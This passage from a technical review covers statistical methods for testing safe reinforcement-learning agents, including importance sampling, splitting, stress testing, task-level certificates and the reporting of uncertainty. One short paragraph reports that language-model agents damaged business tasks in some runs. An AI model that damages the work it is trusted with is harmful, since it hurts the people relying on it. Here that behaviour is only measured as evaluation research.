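Uesato and colleagues argue that the accuracy of their estimates shows good coverage of the different kinds of failure, because neglecting one kind would have made the estimates erratic. They could check the accuracy because they had also run the humanoid through 20 million random trials. A tester who needs importance sampling won't have that many random trials to compare against, and the dead-end example shows that estimates can look steady while missing most of the risk.

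The method assumes that weaker agents fail in ways related to the final agent's failures, which isn't guaranteed. Uesato and colleagues also tried a simpler alternative, replaying the starting conditions that had caused failures in training. For one humanoid agent this found no failures, because the agent had learned to handle those conditions. The researchers suggest running random and guided tests side by side, and using the random result if it contains several failures. This takes at most twice as many episodes as random testing alone.

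### Recent tests of robots and language models

*Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (He, Tian and colleagues, 2026) applies importance sampling to simulated and physical robots. A simulated four-legged robot failed about once in 2,800 episodes. At that rate, it would have failed about 43 times in 120,000 random episodes, but it failed at least 681 times in the weighted test. After further training that concentrated on risky terrain, its estimated failure rate fell from 0.036% to 0.015%.

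They also tested a physical robot that puts a banana on a plate, with 50 weighted trials for each policy. The estimated failure rate fell from 11.2% (95% interval 6.2% to 16.7%) to 3.7% (1.3% to 6.6%). The effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², was only 12.4 because a few trials had most of the total weight. Even so, the interval for the original policy is about as narrow as 140 random trials would give, because the test concentrated on scenes in which the robot tends to fail.

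These are bootstrap intervals, so they don't account for any kind of failure that didn't occur in the 50 trials. He and colleagues also use a single risk model to choose training scenes, switch between two policies during operation, and choose test scenes. If the model wrongly rates some kind of scene as safe, that kind will seldom appear in training or testing.

For a language model, the dangerous condition may be an unlucky sequence of words in its output. In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) change a model's parameters so that a rare output becomes more common. They sample from the changed model and weight each text by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the changed one. For one family of events, with probabilities between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁹, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as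 plain sampling, including the computation needed to change the model.

The estimates are still rough. With GPT-2 Small, an early language model, and 128 samples per estimate, 95% of estimates for events with probability below 10⁻⁷ were typically within a factor of 16 of the truth. That is accurate enough to distinguish a one-in-a-billion risk from a one-in-a-million risk. Yang and colleagues report this percentile instead of the mean squared error because a limited number of repetitions can miss the rare, very large errors that dominate the mean.

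### Splitting

Splitting leaves the conditions as they are and concentrates on runs that are already close to a violation. It goes back to work on nuclear shielding in 1951, where researchers wanted to know how many particles get through. L'Ecuyer, Demers and Tuffin (2006), in *Splitting for Rare-Event Simulation*, describe a version with a series of levels. In SafeDarkRoom with a budget of 5, a violation takes six collisions, so the levels could be two, four and six:

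1. Start 1,000 episodes in random mazes, and save the state of each one that reaches two collisions. Suppose 100 do.
2. Start 1,000 runs from copies of these 100 states. Suppose 50 of the runs reach four collisions.
3. Start another 1,000 runs from copies of those 50 states. Suppose 20 reach six collisions.

The estimated violation rate is 0.1 × 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.01%. If all the runs within each stage were independent, the relative error would be about 28%, and plain sampling would need about 130,000 episodes to match it. The real error is larger because copies of one state share a maze and a history. L'Ecuyer and colleagues show that the product is still correct on average.

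In an idealised case, the most efficient design has a success probability of about 13.5% at each stage, which means about five stages for a violation rate of 1 in 10,000. With 20 stages that each have a 10% success probability, 1,000 runs per stage would estimate an overall probability of 10⁻²⁰ with a relative error of about 42%.

Step-by-step tests of dangerous tasks, such as those that Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues reanalysed, also multiply stage probabilities, but they start each step from a state that the testers prepared. Splitting takes its starting states from the agent's own runs, so nobody has to assume that a prepared state is realistic.

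The main difficulty in splitting is defining "close to a violation". A good measure would include the time remaining, because an agent with two collisions after three of its 30 steps has plenty of time for four more, but one with two collisions after 29 steps can't exceed the budget. Splitting also needs some randomness after each restart, or all copies of a state would behave identically. It doesn't help find violations that occur in a single jump, because there are no near misses to restart from.

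### Directed search

*Adaptive stress testing* uses reinforcement learning to search for failures. A second learning program controls disturbances, such as sensor noise or the movements of other vehicles, and earns reward for making the tested system fail and for using likely disturbances. Lee (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, used this method to find the most likely ways for two aircraft to come dangerously close despite a prototype collision avoidance system.

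Koren and Corso (2020) point out in *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* that the probability of the most likely failure is an upper bound on the probability of any other failure. This bound applies to single sequences of events, not to the total failure rate. If the most likely failing sequence has a probability of 10⁻¹² but a billion others are about as likely, the total rate is about 0.1%. The learning program may also settle on a failure that isn't the most likely one.

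*Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (Corso, Du and colleagues, 2019) reports two other weaknesses of early versions. The search tended to find situations in which no system could have avoided failure, and it kept finding the same types of failure. A maze with a closed ring of obstacles around the start would be an example of the first weakness, since any agent that leaves the ring has to collide. Corso and colleagues found more varied failures by building domain knowledge into the search. Lee's differential version, which looks for failures that occur in one system but not in another, is one way to filter out the unavoidable ones.

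The share of searched mazes in which an agent fails depends on how good the search is, so it isn't a violation rate. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) treats finding a failure, finding the most likely failure and estimating the failure probability as separate problems. The textbook *Algorithms for Validation* (Kochenderfer, Katz and colleagues, 2026) covers both falsification, which is the search for individual failures, and failure probability estimation.

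Still, a single example is enough to prove that an agent can fail, and it may show developers why. Testers can also use the examples to decide which mazes to oversample in a later weighted test. A search that finds nothing is harder to interpret, but it is more convincing if the same search, with the same effort, has found failures in an agent with known defects.

### When the true probabilities are unknown

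Importance sampling needs P(x), the probability of each task in normal use. The tester can calculate it for edge-heavy mazes because their generator is a known formula, but real warehouse layouts have no such formula. According to *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer, 2024), designers typically base these probabilities on real-world data or expert knowledge. Both may be lacking for out-of-distribution tasks.

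An error in P(x) carries over to the result. In the example without dead ends, the estimate of 0.1% was based on the assumption that 1% of mazes are crowded. If the true share is 5%, the violation rate is 0.5%, and the standard error does not reflect this error. Reporting the rate for each kind of maze, here 10% in crowded mazes and zero in the others, lets users apply their own estimate of how common crowded mazes are without running a new test.

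Weighting the results of an old test can't replace a new test on a very different distribution. Suppose a tester wants to weight results from centre-heavy mazes to represent edge-heavy ones, with α = 0.5 in the maze generator and 25 obstacles that we treat as independent. For one obstacle, the average squared weight is about 3.24, which reduces the effective sample size to less than a third. For 25 obstacles, the effective sample size falls by a factor of 3.24²⁵, so the tester would need about six trillion centre-heavy mazes to replace one edge-heavy maze, and has to run the agent in edge-heavy mazes instead.

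### When the agent learns during the test

Weights are more complicated for an adaptive agent because it learns from earlier episodes. Dangerous disturbances that the tester adds in the first episode affect the agent's behaviour in the tenth, so the weight for the tenth episode must include the probability ratios of all disturbances since the deployment began. A deployment of 50 episodes with 30 steps each has up to 1,500 such ratios. If all 1,500 varied independently around 1 with a standard deviation of only 5%, the effective sample size would be about 1/42 of the number of deployments.

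It is more practical to change only how often each maze occurs and let the agent learn normally. Each deployment then has a single weight, which applies to all its episodes. With N deployments in separately drawn mazes, the estimated violation rate in episode k is

(1/N) × Σ w(xᵢ)Vᵢₖ,

where xᵢ is the maze in deployment i, and Vᵢₖ is 1 if episode k of that deployment is a violation and 0 otherwise.

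The mazes that are most dangerous at the start may not be the most dangerous later, because an agent can get worse as its history grows. In the shielding experiments of Kwon and colleagues, the mean cost rose between episodes 20 and 100. A predictor trained on first-episode collisions would favour crowded starting cells and could miss mazes that seem easy at first but where the agent fails later. The predictor should therefore take the episode number as an input, much as Uesato and colleagues included the stage of training, and its training data should include long deployments.

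Testers can also use directed search to look for late failures, and Lipkis and Agogino (2023) demonstrated a form of adaptive stress testing on learning agents. With splitting, the tester can restart a deployment just before its risk rises, but must then copy the agent's memory as well as the maze. For an agent that updates its policy, the copy must also include the current network parameters. In simulation, this mostly requires storage. With a physical robot, the tester can restore the memory but would also have to return the robot and everything around it to their earlier positions.

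## Can a test give a guarantee for the next unseen task?

A test on sampled tasks can support several kinds of guarantee about new tasks from the same distribution. Let J be an agent's true performance on one task, for instance the probability that an episode there stays within budget. A guarantee can give a lower bound on

- the average of J over all tasks,
- the share of tasks on which J reaches some threshold B, or
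- the probability that the next single episode, on a new task, goes well.

An agent might stay within budget in 99% of episodes in nine mazes out of ten, but in only half of the episodes in the tenth. The average of J is then 94.1%. This is also the probability that the next episode in a new maze stays within budget, because the two numbers are always equal when the result is yes or no. But with B = 95%, the agent is good enough in only 90% of mazes. A user who plans 1,000 episodes in one maze should expect either about 10 violations or about 500, depending on the maze, rather than the 59 calculated from the average.

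For returns and costs, the average and the next episode can differ too.

### If the tester knew each task's performance exactly

*High Confidence Generalization for Reinforcement Learning* (Kostas, Chandak and colleagues, 2021) presents training algorithms with probabilistic guarantees that an agent will be safe on new tasks from the training distribution, for several definitions of safety. The analysis assumes that the agent's performance on each sampled task is known exactly.

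Under that assumption, the tester can bound the share of inadequate tasks by drawing n tasks and counting those with J below B. Each task is one independent trial, so the Clopper–Pearson bound applies with tasks in place of episodes. If all 100 drawn tasks are adequate and the permitted error is 1%, at most 1 − 0.01^(1/100) ≈ 4.5% of all tasks are inadequate.

J can realistically be known exactly only in very simple environments. *Probabilistic Performance Guarantees for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (Schnitzer, Jackermeier and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a corridor in which the agent must take five steps and slips off with probability p at each one. The success rate J is then (1 − p)⁵, which is 95.1% when p is 1%. Most environments have no such formula, and the tester has to estimate J from a limited number of trials.

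Treating the estimates as exact would be a mistake. If J is 90% in some maze, there is a 21% chance that all 15 trials succeed, and the tester would then count the maze as meeting a 95% threshold.

### The certificate of Schnitzer and colleagues

Schnitzer and colleagues replace each estimate with a lower bound and then allow for some of these bounds being wrong. Their certificate uses two permitted errors, β for each task and δ for the final result. (Here δ is not the cost budget.) The steps are:

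1. Choose the threshold B and both permitted errors.
2. Draw n tasks independently, and run the agent m times in each.
3. For each task, compute a lower bound on J that holds with confidence 1 − β. For yes-or-no results this is the Clopper–Pearson lower bound, which is β^(1/m) if all m trials succeed.
4. Count the tasks whose lower bound is below B. Call this number k. The other n − k tasks pass.
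5. Choose a number K, up to n − k, of passing tasks whose bounds must be right, and solve this equation for ε:

P(X ≥ K) − (1 − δ/(n + 1)) = P(Y ≤ n − K)

X is the number of successes in n − k independent trials with success probability 1 − β, and Y is the number in n trials with success probability ε. The tester solves the equation for every usable K and keeps the smallest ε. Then, with confidence 1 − δ, the agent reaches B on at least a fraction 1 − ε of all tasks.

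The left side, δ/(n + 1) − P(X < K), is the permitted error minus the probability that too many passing tasks have wrong bounds. If it is negative, that K is unusable. The right side is the probability of drawing at most n − K inadequate tasks if the true share of such tasks is ε. These n − K tasks include the k that failed and any passing tasks whose bounds may be wrong. The permitted error is δ/(n + 1) instead of δ because the tester may try up to n + 1 values of K and pick the best.

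### A worked example

Let n = 100, β = 0.0001 and δ = 0.01, and suppose all 100 tasks pass. K = 100 would require every bound to be right, and the probability of that is 0.9999¹⁰⁰, or 99.0%. This is less than the required 99.99%, so K = 100 can't be used.

With K = 99, the probability of two or more wrong bounds is 0.0049%. The permitted error is 0.01/101, or 0.0099%, which leaves 0.0050% for the right side. The equation becomes

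(1 − ε)¹⁰⁰ + 100ε(1 − ε)⁹⁹ = 0.000050,

and the solution is ε = 0.118. K = 98 gives 0.131, so K = 99 is the best choice. The certificate therefore allows 11.8% of tasks to be inadequate, compared with 4.5% if the tester knew each task's performance exactly. Adding the differences between the two calculations one at a time shows where the loss comes from:

| Calculation | ε |
|---|---|
| Exact performance known | 4.5% |
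| Permitted error divided by 101 | 8.8% |
| One passing task may be inadequate | 11.2% |
| Error set aside for two or more wrong bounds | 11.8% |

More than half of the loss comes from the freedom to choose K after seeing the results.

A simpler argument avoids almost all of it. Let p be the share of inadequate tasks. An inadequate task can pass only if its lower bound is wrong, which happens with probability at most β. A randomly drawn task therefore fails with probability at least p(1 − β). The n tasks are independent, so the tester can apply the Clopper–Pearson bound to the number that fail. If u is the resulting upper bound on the probability of failing, then p ≤ u/(1 − β). In the example u is 4.50%, and dividing it by 0.9999 still gives 4.50% to two decimal places.

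The proof by Schnitzer and colleagues has to allow for a wrong bound on any passing task. The simpler argument uses the fact that a wrong bound does no harm if the task is adequate anyway. It gives a tighter bound when some tasks fail, too. With five failures in 100 tasks, ε is 12.6% instead of 20.4%.

The simpler argument also works with a much larger β, which saves trials. To show that the violation rate in one maze is at most 5%, a tester needs 180 clean episodes if β is 0.0001 but only 59 if β is 0.05. With 100 passing mazes, the whole test takes 5,900 episodes instead of 18,000, and ε is still only 4.50%/0.95 = 4.7%.

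### How the certificates performed

Schnitzer and colleagues tested their certificate in four environments with δ = 0.01 and β = 0.0001:

- In a grid world, an agent reaches its target across one of two slippery bridges. The slip probability is between 20% and 30% on the left bridge and between 0 and 20% on the right. They compared two fixed policies, one for each bridge, using 200 tasks with 1,000 trials each.
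- In Cheetah and Walker, a simulated robot runs or walks with varying mass and body size. The agent receives both values as inputs, and its return is between 0 and 1,000.
- In Zones, a robot visits coloured areas in a prescribed order while avoiding others. Each task has one to three stages.

For the last three environments, they used 50 tasks with 100 trials each, 100 tasks with 300 trials each, and 200 tasks with 1,000 trials each. They repeated each setting with ten different samples of tasks and trials, and compared the average certificate with a reference estimate from ten million trajectories per environment.

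The certified share of adequate tasks was below the reference in every case, as it should be, and followed it closely. The certificate also correctly favoured the right bridge. Computing it took less than 0.02 seconds per threshold on average.

This is good evidence that the method is usable with realistic amounts of data, but ten repetitions can't confirm a confidence level of 99%. If the true level were only 90%, all ten certificates would still be correct 35% of the time. The number of tasks also limits how good a certificate can be, even for a perfect agent:

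| Tasks, all passing | ε, Schnitzer and colleagues | ε, simpler argument |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 20.1% | 8.8% |
| 100 | 11.8% | 4.5% |
| 200 | 7.1% | 2.3% |

More trials per task would not lower these values. They only make it easier for an adequate task to pass.

### A certificate for staying within budget

The experiments certify success rates and returns, but the method also works for cost. The tester scores an episode 1 if its cost is within budget and 0 otherwise, so J is the probability of staying within budget. With B = 95%, a task is adequate if its violation rate is at most 5%. The tester can also require the agent to reach its goal, to rule out idle agents.

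Certifying a 95% chance of staying within budget on each task takes many trials. With 1,000 episodes in a maze and β = 0.0001, the maze passes if it has at most 25 violations, an observed rate of 2.5%. With β = 0.05, it passes with up to 38. Kwon and colleagues use 15 deployments per task. Even if all 15 were clean, the lower bound on that chance would be only 54% with β = 0.0001 and 82% with β = 0.05, well short of 95%.

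If an episode's cost has a known maximum, the tester can instead certify an upper bound on the mean cost. Hoeffding's inequality gives a bound equal to the observed mean plus (b − a)√(ln(1/β)/(2m)), where a and b are the lowest and highest possible costs. In SafeDarkRoom an episode has at most 30 collisions, so 1,000 episodes with β = 0.0001 give a bound 2.0 collisions above the observed mean.

This bound is useless when the assumed range is wide. GS and colleagues ran 10,000 episodes with their TRPO-Lagrangian agent on PointGoal. The mean cost of 29.3 has an upper bound of 44.3, which is informative with a budget of 100. But the mean return of 21.7 has a lower bound of −278, and that margin of 300 implies an assumed range of about 20,000. Other bounds use the observed spread of the results. Schnitzer and colleagues found that one of them, the empirical Bernstein bound, tended to be the tightest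 when each task had many trials.

Some tasks have no natural end, so their trials have to be cut off, say after 1,000 steps. If the agent reaches its goal by then, running longer can't undo the success, so the shortened trials still give a valid lower bound on the probability of success. But an agent that is within a total budget after 1,000 steps may exceed it later, so a certificate for staying within budget covers only the length of the trials.

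### One trial per task or many

The tester can certify the next episode with only one trial in each of many tasks. Each trial is then an independent draw of both a task and an episode, so the ordinary bounds for independent trials apply. If 299 trials in 299 different mazes produce no violations, the tester can be 95% confident that the probability of a violation in the next episode is at most 1%.

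By Markov's inequality, this implies that at most 20% of mazes have a violation rate above 5%. Conversely, if 95% of mazes have a violation rate of at most 5%, the next episode stays within budget with a probability of at least 0.95 × 0.95, or about 90%. Both conversions are valid but give loose bounds, so it's better to certify the quantity the user cares about directly.

Schnitzer and colleagues recommend next-episode guarantees for one-off decisions, such as a medical treatment, where a single failure is unacceptable. For a robot that will work in one warehouse for years, they consider its long-run performance there more relevant. They also argue that a next-episode guarantee can use only one trial per task. This holds for bounds that need independent yes-or-no results, but a tester can average the trials within each task and apply Hoeffding's inequality or a similar bound to the averages.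 With a bound that uses the observed spread of those averages, extra trials per task help if violations are scattered over many tasks, but add little if each task has either no violations or a great many.

### Which tasks, and which agent?

A certificate is valid only if the test tasks are independent draws from the distribution that the agent will meet in use. The tasks may have different dynamics, rewards and sizes, and the agent may have trained on other kinds of task. For example, a certificate from tests on edge-heavy mazes is valid for new edge-heavy mazes even if the agent trained only on centre-heavy ones.

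Test tasks can be dependent without anyone noticing. Suppose a tester builds 100 mazes from the floor plans of ten warehouses. If the agent behaves the same way in all mazes from the same warehouse, the test contains only ten independent tasks, and ε rises from 4.5% to 37%. Tasks that developers picked because they were interesting or difficult can't support this kind of certificate either, because they are not random draws.

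The agent must also be the same in the test and in use. A certificate for one trained agent does not cover another trained from a different seed. An agent that learns from its history can be certified if the tester counts each deployment as one trial, scored for instance by its share of episodes within budget. The certificate then covers only deployments of the tested length that start with an empty memory. It does not cover a robot that carries its memory from one warehouse to the next, or one that keeps learning for 100 episodes when the test deployments had 20.

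Choices made after seeing the results weaken the guarantee. If developers test 20 agents on the same 100 tasks and deliver one that passed them all, they have to divide the permitted probability of error by 20, which raises ε from 4.5% to 7.3%. The threshold B must also be fixed in advance, unless the tester uses the one-sided Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, which holds for all thresholds at once. With 100 tasks and 99% confidence, its upper bound is the observed share of failing tasks plus 15 percentage points.

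### When the distribution changes

An agent can have a certificate with ε = 4.5% and still fail in every maze with dead ends, if such mazes make up 4% of the distribution. The same agent would fail nearly everywhere in a warehouse full of dead ends, although the certificate would still be correct for the original distribution.

A user who can limit how much the mix of tasks changes between test and use can adjust the guarantee. If no kind of task is more than twice as common in use as it was in the test, the share of inadequate tasks at most doubles, from 4.5% to 9%. The share also rises by at most the total variation distance between the two distributions. For complete layouts of centre-heavy and edge-heavy mazes, that distance is at least 0.99, so a certificate based on one generator gives no useful bound for the other. Schnitzer and colleagues leave it to future work to include a measured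 shift in the guarantee, mainly for transfer from simulation to reality.

The certificate can at least help detect a change in the tasks. If 4.5% of tasks are inadequate, the chance that five or more of the first 20 tasks in use will be inadequate is only about 0.2%. A user who sees that many has good reason to suspect that the tasks have changed.

### Separate certificates for each noise level

GS and colleagues issue a separate certificate for each noise level. Each episode starts from a newly drawn initial state, so each certificate is a guarantee for the next episode at that noise level. A buyer who knows how noisy the sensors are can look up the matching certificate.

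The more bounds a test produces, the more likely it is that at least one is wrong. If nine independent bounds each have 90% confidence, all nine hold only 39% of the time. GS and colleagues therefore divide the permitted error of 10% by the number of combinations in a grid (nine or twelve). All the bounds then hold together with at least 90% confidence, so users can combine them. On PointGoal, the bounds on the TRPO-Lagrangian agent's failure rate are 3.3% without noise and 40.0% with 5% observation noise. If the sensors are this noisy in a tenth of episodes and noise-free in the rest, the overall failure rate is at most 0.9 × 3.3% + 0.1 × 40.0%, or about 7%.

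The correction matters most near the limit. On the car task, where an agent passes if its bound is at most 5%, the same algorithm's agent had these results with perfect observations and Gaussian action noise:

| Action noise | Failures in 10,000 episodes | Corrected upper bound | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 460 | 5.10% | Fail |
| 5% | 444 | 4.93% | Pass |
| 10% | 435 | 4.84% | Pass |

The agent fails the noise-free condition only because of the correction, without which the bound would be about 4.9%. Oddly, this means the agent is certified with noisy actions but not with perfect ones. When GS and colleagues randomised the car's physical properties, the agent passed at a level of 25% but failed at 0%, 10% and 50%.

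Differences of this size are mostly chance. "Fail" here means the test didn't show that the failure rate is below 5%, though it may well be. It would be clearer to report three outcomes: shown to be acceptable, shown to be unacceptable, and undecided. If the true failure rate is 4.6%, a 90% chance of passing requires about 35,000 episodes at each noise level.

Testing 900 combinations of levels instead of nine would raise the bound for 460 failures only slightly, from 5.1% to about 5.4%, but the tester would have to run 100 times as many episodes in total. A finer grid would help users whose noise lies between the levels tested so far.

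The correction also covers only one grid at a time. GS and colleagues tested the car agents under seven kinds of disturbance, each with its own permitted error of 10%. If the errors are independent, the nominal probability that all the bounds for one agent hold is 0.9⁷, or about 48%.

### Proofs from assumptions about the tasks

Constrained meta-learning methods prepare an agent on many simulated tasks so that it can learn a new one quickly and safely. Some have a proof of safety on the new task, based on assumptions about how the tasks are related. According to Ni and Kamgarpour, Cho and Sun (2024) guarantee that the final, adapted policy is safe but don't address exploration during adaptation. Xu and Zhu (2025) cover exploration but assume that the new task is known.

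Ni and Kamgarpour remove that assumption. In simulation, their algorithm collects a set of policies that includes a nearly optimal one for almost any task, plus one cautious policy that is safe on all tasks. It starts the new task with the cautious policy, then picks a promising candidate from the set and runs it in a small share of episodes. It increases that share as results match the predicted reward and cost. If they don't match, it discards the candidate and tries another.

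The share is small enough to keep the expected cost within budget even if the candidate incurs the maximum cost every time it runs. For example, with a budget of 5, an expected cost of 2 for the cautious policy and a maximum cost of 30, the candidate may run in up to 3/28 of episodes, or about one in nine. Any of these episodes could cost 30, so the proof limits expected cost but doesn't keep every episode within budget. The limit applies from the first episode onwards, unlike a test-based certificate for average performance over a deployment.

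It depends on two main assumptions. The first is that a single policy satisfies the constraint on every possible task with some margin. In SafeDarkRoom, standing still is such a policy. But diabetes patients differ in insulin sensitivity, so there may be no dosing rule that is safe for all of them, and doing nothing is dangerous.

The second assumption is that the new task comes from the training distribution. The simulated tasks must cover this distribution so densely that nearly every new task closely resembles one of them. Ni and Kamgarpour measure the distance between two tasks by the largest difference in their rewards, costs, starting states or transition probabilities. If later rewards and costs are discounted by 10% per step, the distance to the nearest simulated task must be at most about 1/1,500 of the safety margin. This is feasible when tasks differ in one or two numbers, such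 as friction. But if two mazes have an obstacle in different places, their costs differ by a full collision in at least one cell, so neither maze is close enough to cover the other. SafeDarkRoom has more than 10²⁰ possible layouts, which is too many to cover by simulation.

The guarantee is also probabilistic. It holds with a probability of at least 1 − 26δ − 9δ ln C, where δ is again a permitted error and C is roughly the number of tasks needed to cover the distribution. Because the constants are large, a probability of 95% requires δ to be about 0.001 if C is 10, and the algorithm then starts by drawing 48 million simulated tasks.

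Ni and Kamgarpour tested their algorithm on a 7 × 7 grid where the agent's moves are random with a probability that varies between tasks. More randomness makes the constraint harder to satisfy, so they could find the cautious policy by solving the task with the most randomness. On ten test tasks, their algorithm and all three baselines explored safely, and the algorithm lost about half as much reward while learning as the best baseline. Without the proof, ten tasks with no violations would show only, with 95% confidence, that at most 26% of tasks are unsafe. The case for safety therefore depends mainly on the proof, which holds only under its assumptions.

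Developers can use a test to check those assumptions. If an agent with a proof of safety clearly exceeds its expected-cost budget on several of 100 sampled tasks, either an assumption is false or the software doesn't match the proof. If the agent passes on all 100, the bound of 4.5% holds even if the proof's assumptions are false.

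## How should the results and their uncertainty be reported?

Most papers on safe learning present their main result as a curve with a shaded band, but what the band represents varies. Kwon and colleagues shade one standard error either side of the mean in the shielding paper and two in the algorithm-distillation paper. Other researchers shade a 95% confidence interval or the standard deviation between tasks.

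Suppose a tester runs an agent in 100 mazes with a budget of 5. The average cost is 6 in 60 of the mazes and 1 in the other 40, so the overall mean is 4.0. The possible bands are:

| Band | Range | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| One standard error | 3.8 to 4.2 | Uncertainty about the mean, at about 68% confidence |
| Two standard errors, or a 95% interval | 3.5 to 4.5 | Uncertainty about the mean, at about 95% confidence |
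| One standard deviation between mazes | 1.5 to 6.5 | How much mazes differ |

Both bands for the mean lie entirely below the budget, even though the agent exceeds it in 60% of the mazes. Testing more mazes would narrow the bands but not change that percentage.

A band of two standard errors on either side of the mean matches a 95% confidence interval only when there are many independent results. With three training runs, its confidence level is 82%, and that of a one-standard-error band is 58%.

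*Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (Patterson, Neumann and colleagues, 2023) recommends tolerance intervals for showing how much trained agents differ. A tolerance interval is a range that contains at least a chosen share of the population, say 90%, with a chosen confidence, say 95%. Its width doesn't shrink to zero as results accumulate. A tester can also compute a tolerance interval over mazes, and in the example it would run from 1 to 6.

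### Skewed costs and whole curves

Costs can't be negative, and often most of them are zero and a few are very high. Suppose the agent has a cost of 20 in two of 20 mazes and zero in the rest. The mean is 2, and the usual 95% interval runs from −0.9 to 4.9. Cutting the interval off at zero removes the impossible values but leaves the upper end at 4.9, just under a budget of 5.

That upper end is too low. If every maze costs either 0 or 20, the exact 95% interval for the share of costly mazes is 1.2% to 31.7%. Multiplying by 20 gives an interval of 0.2 to 6.3 for the mean, so the true mean could well be over budget.

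A small sample may also miss the worst outcomes. Patterson and colleagues trained agents with the DQN algorithm on a small navigation task, and about 5% of training runs ended very badly. A set of ten runs has a 60% chance of including none of these. In one such set, four of the intervals they compared overestimated performance and missed the true mean. The researchers needed about 30 runs to estimate the mean accurately.

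Researchers usually compute the band around a learning curve separately at each episode. If a deployment has 50 episodes and the errors are independent, 95% intervals contain the true mean at all 50 points only 8% of the time. Errors at different episodes are usually correlated because the mazes are the same, so the real figure is between 8% and 95%.

To make a band that covers the whole curve, a tester can resample whole mazes and record each resample's largest deviation from the original curve, measured in standard errors. The band should be wide enough to contain 95% of these deviations. With many mazes and 50 episodes, it must extend between 2.0 and 3.3 standard errors on either side of the curve.

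If the ordinary 95% upper bound is below the budget at each episode, that is enough to claim that the mean cost is within budget at *every* episode, without the wider band. If the true mean were over budget at some episode, the bounds could all be below the budget only if that episode's bound were wrong, which happens at most 5% of the time.

Claims need more care when they cover only part of a curve and that part was chosen after seeing the results. In the two navigation environments, Kwon and colleagues' filter at first raised the cost. They report reductions of 25% and 20%, but count only from the episode at which the filtered agent's cost first fell below the unfiltered agent's. In their comparison across budgets, which averages over the whole deployment, the reductions are only 2.1% and 1.0%. The smaller figures are more relevant to a user, who is also affected by the early episodes.

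### Plots of tasks, episodes and budgets

The simplest improvement is to plot one point per task, sorted by cost, with a line at the budget. In the example with 100 mazes, readers would see 60 points above the line.

Some of the scatter in such a plot is due to chance. Suppose an agent has a 10% chance of violating its budget on each deployment, whichever of 30 mazes it is in, and is deployed 15 times in each maze. About six mazes will have no violations, and the worst will typically have four, or 27%. The plot should therefore include the number of deployments behind each point.

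Results for single tasks can show patterns that an average for each model would hide. *No Task Fails Every Time* (2026) tests language-model agents on business tasks, such as correcting the price in a contract, with eight runs per task. In the development tests, agents did damage in 13 combinations of model and task, at rates between 1 in 8 and 3 in 8. A single run of each would have missed 80% of these combinations on average. All four models listed did damage on one task, which involves change requests and accounts for 8 of the 21 damaging runs.

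A tester can show how bad individual episodes are by plotting the share of episodes that exceed each cost level. The agent in the earlier example had zero cost in 90 episodes and a cost of 100 in ten, so its curve stays at 10% up to a cost of 100 and then drops to zero. An agent that always has a cost of 10 has the same mean, but its curve starts at 100% and drops to zero at 10. If the budget is 25, readers can see that the first agent exceeds it in 10% of episodes and the second never does. A logarithmic vertical axis keeps rare, very high costs visible.

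The tester should also put confidence bands on these curves. With one episode from each of 100 mazes, the two-sided Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality gives a 95% confidence band for the whole curve, extending 14 percentage points either side. This is too wide for rare violations, so the tester should add an exact confidence interval for the share of episodes over the budget.

Results for different budgets belong in separate curves. Kwon and colleagues plot average cost against the budget and find that the average exceeds the budget only when the budget is near zero. The plot doesn't show how many individual episodes exceeded the budget. If 100 budgets are spread evenly between 1 and 15, only about seven lie between 1 and 2, which gives little evidence for users with strict budgets. Running every maze at a few fixed budgets, such as 2, 5 and 10, would give enough data for a curve at each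 one.

### Counts and denominators

An error rate of 0% can be based on very different amounts of evidence. *ZeroGate* (2026) tests a system that decides whether AI agents may carry out an action. The system wrongly allowed none of 1,360 requests and wrongly blocked none of 100. Both error rates are 0%, but the 95% intervals extend to 0.28% and 3.7%. *ZeroGate* adds that the test requests are related to each other and were written for the test, so these intervals don't bound the error rate against real attacks.

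Reports should also name the method used to calculate each interval. *We Fixed the Scorer First* (2026), on AI code review, reports no wrong claims among 178 and attributes its upper limit of about 2.1% to the rule of three. That rule gives 3/178, or 1.7%, while a two-sided 95% interval gives 2.1%. In the same paper, one reviewing system seemed to do twice as well as another until the comparison used matching denominators, which gave 18 of 24 (75%) and 9 of 17 (53%).

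*One note in three* (2026), an audit of AI systems that write doctors' notes, follows two rules that also suit tests of safe agents. It never compares a rate per note with a rate per sentence, and a tester similarly shouldn't compare a violation rate per episode with one per deployment. It also lists error types it didn't look for as "not measured" instead of zero. A test that records collisions but not speed should list speeding the same way.

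Crashed episodes can change the violation rate a lot, depending on how the tester counts them. Suppose 40 of 1,000 episodes crash and ten of the other 960 contain violations. The violation rate is 1.0% if the tester drops the crashes and 5.0% if the tester counts them all as violations. *ZeroGate* keeps crashed episodes in the denominator and reports their number separately, so readers can work out both figures.

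### Many environments, measures and methods

Kwon and colleagues compare their filter with four other methods in five environments, on both return and cost, which makes 40 comparisons. If all the methods were equally good and the comparisons independent, about two would be significant at the usual 5% level by luck, and the probability of at least one would be 87%.

The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% among the comparisons, as GS and colleagues did with the permitted error for their noise levels. Holm's method gives the same protection and finds at least as many real differences. It uses p-values, where a p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the methods were equally good:

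1. Sort the m p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the smallest with 5%/m, the next with 5%/(m − 1), and so on.
3. Stop at the first p-value above its threshold. Only the differences before it count as established.

The correction matters for the algorithm-distillation results. When training runs are the unit of analysis, the interval for the difference in cost between A-Lag and Safe AD excludes zero only in CarGoal, one of the five environments, where the p-value is about 0.019. With five environments, the smallest p-value must be at most 0.01, so A-Lag's advantage isn't established in any single environment, though a test with three runs could easily miss a real advantage.

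Researchers can avoid much of this loss by naming one main result in advance, such as the average percentage change in cost over all five environments. That result needs no correction, and they can present the others as exploratory.

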